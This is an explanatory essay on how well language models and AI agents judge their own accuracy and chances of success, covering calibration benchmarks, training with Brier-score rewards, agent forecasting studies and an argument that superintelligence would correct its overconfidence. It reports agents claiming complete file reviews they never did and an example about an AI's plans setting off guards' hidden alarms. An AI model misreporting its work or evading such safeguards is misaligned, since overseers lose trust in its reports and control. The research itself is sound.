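A low hallucination rate doesn't prove that a model knows what it doesn't know, because the rate also depends on how sure the model has to be before it answers. The rate here is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model either gets wrong or declines. A model that answers all 100 questions and gets 60 right makes 40 errors and declines none, so its rate is 100%. If it instead tossed a coin before each question and declined on tails, it would on average get 30 right, get 20 wrong and decline 50. Its rate would fall to 20/70, or 29%,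 even though the coin tosses are unrelated to what the model knows.

Some of the lowest rates belong to models that are tiny by current standards. Before the test was revised, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate of all, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters. On the revised test, LFM3-1.7B comes third with 8%, far ahead of Claude Fable 5.2. These models presumably decline to answer nearly every question, which may be a sensible policy for a model that knows very little.

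The net score is harder to inflate by declining questions. The coin-tossing model's net score falls from 20 to 10 because it declines more questions it would have got right than wrong. Declining raises the net score only if the model would have got fewer than half of the declined questions right. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved on this measure, scoring about 15 points above its predecessor.

The evidence is less clear for Gemini 4 Argon. Versions of Fable 5.2 have the three best net scores on the revised test, the lowest of which is 64. If Argon scored no higher than that with a 4% hallucination rate, it answered at most about 66% of the questions correctly, at least 13 points fewer than Fable 5.2. That gap may include both facts Argon lacks and correct answers it withheld. A published AUROC would settle this. Someone who needs as many answers as possible would pick Fable 5.2, while a pharmacist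 checking doses might prefer Argon.

### Hard questions and easy ones

Researchers can ask models for a probability with each answer instead of letting them decline. The results then don't depend on a model's policy about when to decline, but they are subject to the hard-easy effect, the tendency to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

The best demonstration in language models is the preregistered study by Michael and colleagues, which found nine points of overconfidence overall, but with wide variation. The eleven models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right. On easier questions about science and reading comprehension, all but the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, were consistently underconfident.

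Subjects could differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers built LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. In this test, models guess a person's age at death to within a margin that ranges from 1 to 20 years, and US life tables give the true chance that the guess is correct. When the guess had to fall within one year, the models were overconfident by about 25 percentage points. At 20 years they were underconfident by more than 11 points, with an average stated confidence of 80.5% against a true chance of 92.0%.

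So their confidence moved in the right direction but not far enough, because confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and changes less than accuracy does.

Because of the hard-easy effect, a model can seem to have stopped being overconfident when the questions have only become easier for it. Suppose that the average confidence of every model in a family is 40% plus half its accuracy. The first model gets 20% of a new benchmark right and states 50% confidence, so it is overconfident by 30 points. A later model gets 80% right and states 80%, so it looks perfectly calibrated. Its successor gets 95% right and states 87.5%, so it looks underconfident by 7.5 points. The later models are no better at judging themselves, because all three follow the same formula. If the last model got only 20% right on a harder benchmark, it would be overconfident by 30 points, just as the first model was.

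To detect a real improvement, one has to compare models at equal accuracy or measure how strongly confidence responds to difficulty. LifeEval allows both. Five of the eleven models were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and six were ordinary chat models:

| | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance that the guess was right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
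| Average stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Extra overconfidence per 10 points of added difficulty | 1.7 points | 7.3 points |

The two groups guessed about equally well, and no strategy could have averaged more than 56.8%, but the reasoning models were much better calibrated. At the other extreme, the confidence of Anthropic's old Claude Haiku 3 hardly changed with difficulty and averaged 79.8%, when the true chance was 53.0%.

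This is among the better evidence that more advanced models judge themselves better, since greater accuracy can't account for it. But LifeEval states the required margin, and models may have seen the life tables in training, so a model that remembers them can calculate the right confidence. Real factual questions rarely show their difficulty so clearly. Calibration also didn't improve with every release. Claude Sonnet 4 was worse calibrated than the older Sonnet 3.7 because it was underconfident.

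### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many academic fields, has the longest public record of stated confidence of any benchmark. Contributors had to submit questions that several leading models failed. This selection built in low accuracy and some overconfidence from the start, as it would in any test assembled from a system's failures.

The size of it was still remarkable. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, the page of the data company that created the benchmark with the Center for AI Safety, the first models got less than 10% right with calibration errors above 80%. (This error resembles ECE but squares the gaps before averaging and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more.) Soon afterwards the figures began to fall. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, followed them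 through four OpenAI models:

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error | Error with random confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83% | 45% |
| o3-mini | 13.4% | 96% | 80% | 42% |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57% | 39% |
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34% | 36% |

For the last column, Han and colleagues replaced each model's stated confidence with a random number between 0 and 100 and computed the error again. The three other models' stated confidence had a far larger error than the random numbers, while o3's had about the same error. o3's more confident answers were not clearly more likely to be right. It had spread its confidence over the whole range, which greatly lowers the error on a test where almost every answer is wrong.

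Han and colleagues then gave the models GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that all of them could do. o3 got 96.7% right but stated only 84% confidence, and its calibration error was 24%. The error was 4% for o1, which had seemed poorly calibrated and stated 100% confidence. Asking o3 to explain its confidence cut its error to 9% without changing its accuracy, even though it didn't give the explanations. Because calibration error can change this much with the wording of the question, it is weak evidence for a trend.

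o3 could roughly distinguish a hard exam from an easy one. Between the two tests, its accuracy differed by 76 points and its confidence by 29, so its confidence changed by about 0.38 points for each point of accuracy, compared with 0.08 for o1. But o3 couldn't identify which of its answers on the hard exam were right, which is the ability a user would need.

By August 2025 the most accurate model on Scale AI's leaderboard had an accuracy of 25% and a calibration error of 50%. Six models had accuracy between 17.8% and 21.6%, but their calibration errors ranged from 34% to 72%. As on AA-Omniscience, models with similar accuracy differed widely in confidence.

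Since then accuracy has more than doubled, with Claude Fable 5.1 reaching 59.1% in September 2026. If that model had o1's habits and stated 93% confidence on every answer, its average confidence would exceed its accuracy by only 34 points. That would match o3's much-improved calibration error without any gain in self-knowledge. A low calibration error on this exam would therefore be much weaker evidence of self-knowledge for a 2026 model than it would have been in early 2025. Artificial Analysis has since adopted a refined set of 1,000 questions from the exam for its index, and scores only whether the answers are right.

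### Training for honest confidence

If models guess largely because of what developers reward, a different reward should reduce guessing. One option is to penalize wrong answers and let the model decline to answer. The size of the penalty determines how confident the model must be before it answers, so a user who needs more certainty than the developer chose can't raise that threshold. Training a model to state its confidence lets users decide for themselves how much is enough.

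Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tried this with a reward that combines correctness with the Brier score. The model works through a question, gives an answer and states a probability q that the answer is right. Its reward is

correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong answer costs 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.01 at 10%. Ordinary training would give 1 and 0 here whatever the model stated, so it has no reason to produce honest numbers.

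The correctness term is necessary because, under the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by answering nonsense and stating 0% confidence. With the combined reward, an answer with probability p of being right earns p² on average if the model states p as its confidence. Since p² rises with p, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its actual probability of being right.

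Not every proper scoring rule would work. With a logarithmic penalty, which grows without limit as confidence in a wrong answer approaches 100%, an answer given with an honest 50% confidence would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. A nonsense answer given with 0% confidence would earn zero, so the model would score higher by answering wrongly on purpose whenever it was unsure.

In the experiment, the method worked well on the kind of question used for training. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.37 after ordinary training and 0.03 after training with the combined reward. Accuracy was nearly the same after both, but ordinary training made calibration worse.

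Calibration also improved on datasets not used in training, but considerably more error remained there than on HotpotQA. Experiments by Kadavath and colleagues and by Steyvers and colleagues showed a similar pattern, with smaller gains on questions unlike those used in training.

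## Whether AI agents can predict their own success

A language model can answer a factual question in one reply, but an agent fixing a software bug may run dozens of commands, and one mistake can spoil the result. To predict whether it will succeed, the agent has to estimate how hard the job is and how reliably it completes similar jobs. Researchers have mostly studied this with programming tasks, because automatic tests can check whether the code works. In nearly every experiment so far, agents predicted considerably higher success rates than they achieved.

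### Forecasts from the task description

In the first of three experiments, Barkan and colleagues showed language models 1,140 short Python tasks and asked for the probability that they would solve each one. They told the models not to solve the tasks and warned that a failure after a confident forecast would have serious consequences. The models then attempted the tasks in a separate run. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve.

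Each generally more capable Claude model from Anthropic was less overconfident than the one before, and AUROC tended to rise as well. Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's GPT models showed no such trend, although several of them still had a higher AUROC than most Claude models. The researchers had to switch off hidden reasoning in newer models such as GPT-5.1, because these models could otherwise have solved a task before forecasting the result. They might have made better forecasts with reasoning left on.

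*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) studied longer jobs that agents do by typing commands into a terminal, such as configuring a server. The researchers asked three models to forecast their own success from the task description alone, then compared the forecasts with the results of up to 32 attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open-weight models, was overconfident by 13 percentage points on an easier set of tasks and by 15 on a harder set. Qwen3.5-9B, which is small enough to run on a personal computer, was overconfident by 38 and 41 points.

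Adding each gap to the model's success rate gives its average forecast:

| Model | Easier set: forecast | Easier set: actual | Harder set: forecast | Harder set: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 86% | 73% | 77% | 62% |
| Tmax-9B | 77% | 55% | 56% | 32% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 42% | 63% | 22% |

On the easier set, the three models' average forecasts are within 9 points of each other, while their success rates differ by up to 31 points. GLM-5.2 was less overconfident because it succeeded more often, not because its forecast was lower. The hard-easy effect would produce this pattern. Tmax-9B is Qwen3.5-9B with further training on terminal tasks. That training raised the success rate by 13 points and lowered the average forecast by only about 3, so most of the improvement in calibration came from the higher success rate.

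GLM-5.2's forecasts were also not much use for choosing between tasks. Its Brier score on the easier set was 0.21. Forecasting its actual success rate, 73%, for every task would have scored slightly better, at about 0.20 (0.73 × 0.27). Lowering all its forecasts by 13 points to remove the average error would improve the score only to about 0.19.

As with factual questions, models may be basing their forecasts on how manageable a task looks, with little regard to which model will attempt it. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both gave themselves an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. On some other tasks, the two models' forecasts differed as they should. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) similarly found that, in simple text tests, frontier models' predictions of their own behaviour fitted the behaviour of smaller models about as well.

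### When failure costs money

In their second experiment, with the coding jobs that paid or cost a dollar, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts in a row. If the model accepted one, it wrote the code and learned the result, and it could still see all of this when the next offer came. They also told the models to learn from past failures.

They built 512 such series, drawing equally from 271 tasks that all the original models could solve and 193 that none could. A model that accepted every contract would therefore break even on average, while one with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract.

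The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to earn substantially more. Claude Sonnet 3.5 gradually accepted fewer contracts, and from the fifth onward it accepted about half, which is the ideal rate. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost no profit. The successful models became only slightly better at telling good contracts from bad ones. They made money mainly by accepting fewer contracts, which worked because they could already pick out the better ones to some extent. More capable models usually did better, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models. At the ninth contract, every model still estimated its chance of success at above 50% on average.

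To test whether the decisions were rational given these forecasts, Barkan and colleagues looked for a cut-off forecast above which each model accepted and below which it declined. They let the cut-off vary with the money the model had made so far. This rule correctly predicted nearly all the decisions.

The cut-off also shows how heavily a model weighs losses against gains. Suppose a model that has made no money accepts only contracts with at least a 70% chance of success. At exactly 70% it should be indifferent between accepting and declining, so 0.7 times the value of gaining a dollar equals 0.3 times the cost of losing one. A loss then counts about 2.3 times as much as an equal gain. All the models weighed losses more heavily than gains, which helps explain why a small fall in their forecasts led them to turn down many more contracts.

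Barkan and colleagues also report that every model valued more money over less, as a rational agent should. This adds nothing to the evidence, because their formula guarantees it. If p is the cut-off and u(w) is the value of having w dollars, indifference means

p × [u(w + 1) − u(w)] = (1 − p) × [u(w) − u(w − 1)]

For any cut-off between 0 and 100%, if one dollar has positive value, the next dollar must too. The real evidence of rationality is how well the cut-offs predict the decisions.

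Even that evidence is limited, because the models wrote the forecast and then the decision in the same reply, and may have based the decision on the number. When nobody asks for a forecast, they may decide on some other basis. Ackerman (2026), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, points out that models can use their training text to describe themselves convincingly, and recommends testing their behaviour instead. A stronger version of the contracts experiment would collect forecasts and decisions in separate runs.

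### Forecasts during the work

Barkan and colleagues' third experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Models could run up to 70 commands on each problem and gave a new forecast of their own success after every command. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although the researchers had expected the forecasts to improve as the models learned more about the problem. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident.

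The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would go on to solve, which at first improved their AUROC. Their confidence then rose slowly on the tasks they would fail, until their AUROC was lower than at the start. Most OpenAI models got better at telling the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Models that reasoned before acting did no better than the others, so the lack of hidden reasoning was probably not the main cause of the bad forecasts in the earlier experiments.

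Kaddour and colleagues found almost the opposite on 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical solution changes about 107 lines of code in four files. They had a second copy of each model read the record of the first copy's work a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. Between the first and last readings, average confidence fell from 67% to 47% for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 87% to 67% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 58% to 17% for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude solved 27% of the tasks, so it ended up underconfident.

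These doubts did little to help tell successes from failures, because confidence fell about as far in successful attempts as in failed ones. A supervisor who stopped work whenever confidence dropped would have stopped many attempts that would have succeeded. Gemini was a partial exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

The two studies' results may conflict because Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent about its own progress, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a fresh copy. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that an agent already committed to an action tends to justify it. But the studies also used different models and tasks, so comparing them cannot show whether this is the reason.

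Halfway through a task, an agent sometimes lacks good evidence about whether it will succeed. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models answer questions that required long web searches. Halfway through a search, the AUROC of the models' stated confidence averaged 0.60. It was still below 0.70 when the search was 90% complete, then jumped to 0.85 at the end. On one set of questions, the agents changed direction at least once in 87% of searches. Their early confidence often concerned a line of search that they later abandoned, so it was a poor guide to the final answer.

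### Judging finished work

Kaddour and colleagues also asked separate copies of the model to predict success before the work began and after the patch (the proposed change to the code) was complete. These copies could read the project's files but could not run the tests that would decide the result. In another version, the researchers told the copy reviewing the patch to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

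| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Forecast before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

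Asking another company's model for a second opinion would not have helped much. Before the work began, the three models each predicted whether an attempt would succeed. All three agreed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct.

AUROC was lower after the work than before it for all three models, even though a reviewer with a finished patch has more information than a forecaster without one. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention to how the code looks and away from what makes the task difficult. In one task, which involved a dark-mode setting for a web browser, the model first gave a 45% chance of success and noted that the solution depended on the exact name of an option in other software, which it could not look up. After seeing the patch, the reviewer judged that the logic seemed sound and gave an 82% chance, but the patch failed.

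The sample is too small to establish that patches mislead reviewers in general. GPT-5.2-Codex's AUROC had a 95% confidence interval of 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Claude Opus 4.5, the intervals were 0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67. Each model's two intervals overlap heavily, and all four include 0.50, which is chance level. Average confidence didn't clearly rise after the work either. It went up by 3 points for GPT-5.2-Codex and fell for the other two models. But the overconfidence itself is much too large for sampling error to explain.

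Luck may also explain some of the poor discrimination. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) ran many agent setups five times each on scientific tasks. In 42% of the setups, the agent finished the task in some runs but not in others. If an agent had an even chance of success on every task, its forecasts before starting would have an AUROC of 0.5 even if it knew its chances exactly. But luck can't explain why the average forecast is too high.

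Looking for bugs lowered reviewers' average estimates of success by 12 to 15 percentage points. One patch that failed was a one-line fix for a library catalogue. An ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of working. The reviewer looking for bugs gave it 25%, after following the data further and finding that another part of the program would still leave out the missing field.

The instruction seems to have helped Claude and Gemini find real faults. Claude's estimates fell by 16 points on patches that failed and by 8 on patches that worked, and Gemini's fell by 18 and 5, but neither difference was statistically significant. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by 12 and 11 points, so the instruction apparently just made it more pessimistic about all patches. The extra scrutiny raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

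Favouritism towards their own work doesn't explain the models' overconfidence. In a smaller test on 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own.

More capable models seem to be better at recognizing good work. Suvarna and colleagues had each model pick the best of 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each of the easier terminal tasks. Random choices would have succeeded 42% of the time, and even perfect ones would have succeeded only 85% of the time, because on some tasks every attempt had failed. Qwen3.5-9B's choices succeeded 54% of the time and GLM-5.2's 65%. Both models judged the same attempts, so this difference, unlike the forecasts, does not depend on how often each model solves the tasks itself. On one of the harder tasks, where only one attempt had worked, Qwen3.5-9B rated 31 of the 32 as successful.

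Predictions were better still for web searches, with an AUROC of 0.85 at the end. A successful search often turns up a page that confirms the answer, whereas someone reading a patch has to work out how the program will behave. How well an agent can judge its own work probably depends as much on the evidence the task provides as on the agent.

### Models from late 2026

Newer models are still overconfident, at least in simulated households. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 100 chores such as washing one's face and then eating some bread. The simulator sometimes interfered, for example by making the agent drop what it was holding. Before, during and after each task, the model stated which requirements it would meet or had met, and how sure it was. All eight were generally overconfident at every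 stage.

For forecasts made before starting, ECE ranged from 0.14 for GPT-6.1 Terra to 0.55 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The nominally stronger GPT-6.1 Sol had an ECE of 0.34, but Terra also succeeded at more tasks, so its lower ECE may be the hard-easy effect again. AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.87, much better than in the study by Kaddour and colleagues. That may be partly because the tasks ranged from waving a hand to long sequences of errands, which made it easy to see which were hard. The eight models didn't include the strongest public ones, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

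Models in this study also sometimes reported progress that had not happened. One agent that was supposed to eat bread picked up and ate an aubergine instead, and was 96% sure that it had made progress. After such mistakes, models' confidence in finishing the whole task tended to rise, though by less than after real progress.

Claude Opus 5 seemed to be an exception to this overconfidence in one experiment, but it scored so high that it had almost no room to overrate itself. *your agents are not time aware*, a LessWrong post from August 2026, describes the experiment, in which agents rebuilt programs from their documentation and compiled versions, then rated their work from 0 to 100. Opus 5 averaged about 97% and usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes rated itself in the mid-90s when its true score was below 50. On one program where the two models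 scored only 7% and 14.5%, both guessed about 70%.

An agent's final report can also be wrong about facts in its own log. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Tosato (2026) asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files. The agents didn't open every file in 68% of runs, and in 80% of those runs the final report claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. The agent's log recorded which files it had opened, so this was an error in reporting rather than forecasting. A confident report may therefore not reflect the evidence available to the agent.

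### Comparison with people

People are overconfident too, but they appear to learn more from doing a task. Trent Cash, Danny Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) asked people and four chatbots to estimate their scores before and after answering trivia questions, predicting football results and the Academy Awards, and playing a game of identifying sketches. Bittel, in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, reports that both groups started out overconfident. Cash describes a typical person as expecting 18 right answers, getting 15 and then estimating that they got 16. The chatbots, if anything, tended to become more overconfident after the task.

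Google's Gemini misjudged itself the most. It expected to identify about 10 of 20 sketches, got fewer than one right on average, and afterwards estimated that it had got 14. The researchers collected their data over two years with successive versions of each chatbot, all of which are now old. More recent agents do revise their confidence when they get good evidence during a task. In the web searches that Li and colleagues studied, agents that answered correctly were 15 points more confident at the end than earlier in the search, and agents that answered incorrectly were 6 points less confident.

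People are also bad at using past results to plan their next task. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) reviews research on this problem, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. People forecasting their own work tend to imagine the plan going well and set aside their experience of similar plans that failed. Observers forecast better because they pay more attention to past results. The models in the contracts experiment were similarly slow to learn from their failures. Barkan and colleagues considered it too expensive to give people the same long coding tasks, and nobody has done it yet, so we don't know whether programmers would predict their own success any better.

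### Learning from past results

Recalibration systematically uses past results to correct an agent's estimates. When Kaddour and colleagues rescaled GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates, the calibration error almost vanished, but the estimates were no better at distinguishing patches that worked from patches that failed. They contained so little information about which patches worked that the best correction was to move nearly all of them close to the overall success rate of 35%.

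In an extreme case reported by Yang and colleagues, Gemini 3.8 Flash was nearly at chance in recognizing whether its latest action had made progress (AUROC 0.53). Recalibration moved all its confidence scores into a single bin, which reduced its expected calibration error from 0.20 to 0.0003. Unlike recalibration, looking for bugs may uncover new evidence about a particular patch.

Another approach is to train the agent on the outcomes of its own attempts. Hathidara (2026) did this in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* with Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model, in a text-based game about household tasks. At each step the model estimated the chance that its whole attempt would succeed, and after the attempt ended, Hathidara rewarded each estimate according to its Brier score. The training reduced ECE from 0.42 to below 0.12 without making the agent worse at the tasks. The trained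 agent could often predict from the first step which tasks it would fail, but it had more trouble predicting which of several attempts at the same task would fail.

These methods need many results from similar tasks. Such results are easy to get in software, where tests can grade thousands of attempts within hours. No such record exists for a plan to win an election, and a correction learned from bug fixes could be badly wrong for it, just as lowering every estimate to 35% would be wrong for tasks that the agent usually completes. Coding experiments therefore can't show how overconfident an agent would be about a large real-world plan. Still, the models in the contracts experiment remained overconfident even though they learned the result of every contract they took, so there is little reason to expect similar models to forecast better where results are rare.

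## The argument that a smarter system would correct its own overconfidence

A sensible person who kept failing as the models in the contracts experiment did would probably notice their overconfidence eventually, and a superintelligence should notice its own sooner. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of this argument, a superintelligence would be epistemically efficient. *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an article on Arbital, an AI alignment reference site that Yudkowsky helped to found, defines an agent as epistemically efficient relative to you in some domain if you cannot predict the direction of its errors there.

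The article's example is the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. A superintelligence may well not know the exact number. But it would be odd if we knew beforehand that its estimate would be 10% too high. It could follow the same reasoning we used to predict the error and lower its estimate accordingly.

If we replace the 10% with overconfidence, the argument runs as follows:

1. If we can predict that a superintelligence will be overconfident about something, it can predict this too.
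2. A system that knows it is overconfident can correct for it.
3. It has reason to make the correction.
4. So we cannot predict that a superintelligence will be overconfident.

Suppose an observer, given everything she knows, expects the system's estimates to exceed the truth by b on average. If the system has b, it can correct its estimates by subtracting b from each, which reduces the average excess to zero and the mean squared error by b².

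The argument doesn't depend on how the system works or how its developers trained it, so it is useful for thinking about systems that don't exist yet. For the same reason, we can't use it to determine which systems satisfy its premises.

### Errors whose direction nobody can foresee

Arbital compares an efficient agent to the stock market. Almost nobody can reliably predict that a large company's share price will rise or fall by 10% over the next month. Anyone who could would trade on it, and the trading would move the price until the opportunity was gone. Share prices can still be badly wrong, and sometimes they correct sharply, but people can't predict which way they will go.

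A superintelligence could be badly wrong in the same way. Suppose it estimates the number of hydrogen atoms in each of a thousand stars, and half of its estimates are 40% too high while the other half are 40% too low. The system is still efficient if nobody can tell which estimates are too high and which are too low. A system whose estimates were all exactly 10% too high would be much more accurate but not efficient, because its errors would be predictable.

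The same holds for plans. Suppose a system gives each of a hundred plans a 90% chance of success, and ten of them fail. The system has made no predictable error unless someone could have said beforehand which plans should have had a lower probability, though some of the ten failures might still be disasters.

"Unpredictable direction" needs qualifying, though. Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, points out that we should sometimes be able to predict which way our beliefs will move. Someone who is 90% sure that a plan will work should expect to become more confident, because nine times in ten she will see it succeed. Her confidence will rise by 10 points if the plan succeeds and fall by 90 if it fails. Since 0.9 × 10 equals 0.1 × 90, the average change is zero. An efficient agent's errors have to balance in the same way when weighted by size.

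Arbital's example of people who sell options, contracts that let the buyer trade a share at a fixed price, fits this description. A seller may make a little money every month and then lose it all at once. An observer who saw only the good months would think she had found a predictable error in the market's prices.

Carlsmith also points out that you should never think it more than 50% likely that your probability for something will later double. If a system gives its plan a 5% chance of failure but thinks closer study would probably raise this to 10% or more, its 5% is already too low. A system could use this bound to find some of its own overconfidence without waiting for results.

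### Whether it would see every bias that we see

A commenter on the Arbital article offers a short proof that a superintelligence would be efficient at everything. The commenter assumes that an AI never knowingly keeps a bias, and that a superintelligence is, by definition, better than humans at predicting the remaining errors in its estimates. If humans could predict such an error, the superintelligence could too, and would already have removed it.

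A superintelligence is not by definition better than us at every task, and judging its own errors could be one of the exceptions. Even if it were much better than us at this, it might miss some errors that we catch. Suppose its estimates contain 100 biases, of which it detects 95 and human researchers detect 20. If any of the researchers' 20 is among the five it missed, they can predict an error that it can't. If their 20 are a random sample of the 100, the chance of this is about 68%. For its estimates to be efficient, the researchers must find no bias that it missed, which is a far stronger condition than being worse than it at finding biases.

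In practice, the humans would usually lose their advantage once they shared what they knew, because an AI can read all the published research on overconfidence in AI systems, including studies of its own predecessors. They would keep it only for knowledge that they hold secret or cannot put into words. For example, the people guarding a computer system may know of an alarm that an AI has not discovered, and could then predict that the AI will overrate any plan that would set it off. The AI could allow for hidden alarms in general, but it wouldn't know which of its plans to trust less.

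Knowing that a bias exists is also different from knowing its size. People who learn about one of their biases often correct too little or too much, and have trouble telling which. A superintelligence in that position might still be efficient, as long as no observer could tell which either. (Logic also limits what a system can prove about its own reliability, which is a separate problem.)

The comparison with markets has a weakness. Share prices become more accurate because outsiders who spot an error can make money by correcting it. Arbital notes that this does not work for decisions inside a company. A share price often jumps when a company fires its chief executive, because many investors had thought for years that keeping her was a mistake but had no way to profit from ending it. A single AI resembles the company more than the market. Some part of it has to look for errors in its estimates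 and be able to change them, and high intelligence elsewhere in the system doesn't guarantee that such a part exists.

### How easy the correction would be

A general habit of overconfidence is easy to detect. After 20 tasks, an agent that states 90% confidence but succeeds 60% of the time will typically have 12 successes and 8 failures. That record is about 500 times more likely if the true success rate is 60% than if it is 90%. The agent can then easily correct the habit by lowering its estimates, at least in its written reasoning.

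Some people who worry about AI risk don't worry about overconfidence. They argue that an AI would need to do difficult research before it could threaten the world, and that research requires constantly deciding which ideas are worth pursuing. A system that overrated all its ideas would keep working on dead ends. To succeed anyway, it would have to be good at learning from nearly every kind of mistake except this simple one. On this view, today's models are a poor guide to future systems because they learn so little from their own work after training.

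Their opponents reply that to correct itself reliably, a system has to collect past questions whose answers it can look up and test itself on them. For example, a doctor might ask how likely a blood test is to show raised troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, in a patient with crushing chest pain that spreads to the left arm. With enough hospital records, an AI could measure its bias on this question and thousands of similar ones. The opponents accept that such a procedure exists for almost any class of question, but they doubt that the first dangerous systems will have carried it out everywhere it matters.

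Even a smarter system may be slow to correct its overconfidence, because the evidence it needs can take a long time to gather. Suppose a system believes that its designs are 99.9% safe when the real figure is 99%. Failures are then ten times as common as it thinks, but there is still a 37% chance that a hundred designs will all work. The next thousand tests may take an afternoon if the designs are computer programs, but the system might have to wait decades for the same evidence if they are power stations.

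A system can also be overconfident about some tasks because it doesn't notice how they differ from the rest. Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of 950 ordinary tasks and 40% of 50 tasks that have some unusual feature. If it misses the feature and gives every task an 87.5% chance of success, it looks perfectly calibrated overall, because it succeeds at 875 of the 1,000 tasks. But it is overconfident by 47.5 points on the 50 unusual ones. Lowering every estimate would make it more underconfident about the other 950. People might notice the unusual group before the AI does if, for example, they could see a pattern in a chart that the AI read poorly.

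Finally, the system may never have checked whether it is overconfident. Testing takes time and computing power, so it makes sense to ignore questions that seem unimportant. But if the world changes, a question the system ignored can start to affect many of its decisions.

Those who expect easy self-correction accept that a capable system might make poor predictions where it has little data, but they don't count this as general overconfidence. Their main disagreement with skeptics is whether a correction learned in one area will carry over to another. A superintelligence could record how far its first estimates overshoot whenever it enters a new field, and reduce its confidence accordingly in the next one. It might do this well, because being good at research means generalizing well from little data.

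Steyvers and colleagues found that training current models in one kind of confidence judgement often failed to help with another. But these models are much weaker learners than a superintelligence would be, so the evidence bears mainly on systems of the next few years. The premise that a system can correct a known bias looks strong for biases that show up across all its work, but much weaker for a bias confined to an area where it rarely finds out whether it was right.

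Developers might correct an AI's overconfidence if the AI did not. But AI companies have released products with faults that seemed far easier to fix than overconfidence, so they may not apply a remedy even if an easy one exists.

### Whether accuracy always pays

Accurate estimates help with almost any goal, so a system seems to have reason to correct its overconfidence. Humans are a possible counterexample, since natural selection has had a long time to make us accurate and many of us still overrate ourselves. Johnson and Fowler's model in *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (2009) shows how selection could favour overconfidence.

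Two individuals want the same resource, which is worth r, and each decides whether to claim it. If only one does, it gets the resource for nothing. If both do, they fight, each pays a cost c, and the stronger takes the resource. The expected payoff is

p(win) × (r − c) − p(lose) × c + p(unopposed) × r

Each individual knows its own strength but misjudges its rival's. In the simplest version, it is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate the rival, always by the same amount. An individual claims the resource whenever it believes it is stronger. An overconfident individual adds a fixed amount to its own strength before comparing the two.

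Johnson and Fowler prove that when r/c is above 3/2, the only stable population is one in which everybody is overconfident by exactly the size of the error. The reason is easiest to see if the error is much larger than the real differences in strength. If an overconfident individual overrates its rival, the two mistakes cancel and it judges correctly. If it underrates its rival, it claims the resource regardless. It therefore never walks away from a fight that it would have won. The table works out what different individuals would earn on average against rivals who are overconfident in this way:

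| | Claims when stronger | Claims when weaker | Average payoff | With r = 2, c = 1 | With r = 1, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | Always | Half the time | r/2 − c/2 | 0.5 | 0 |
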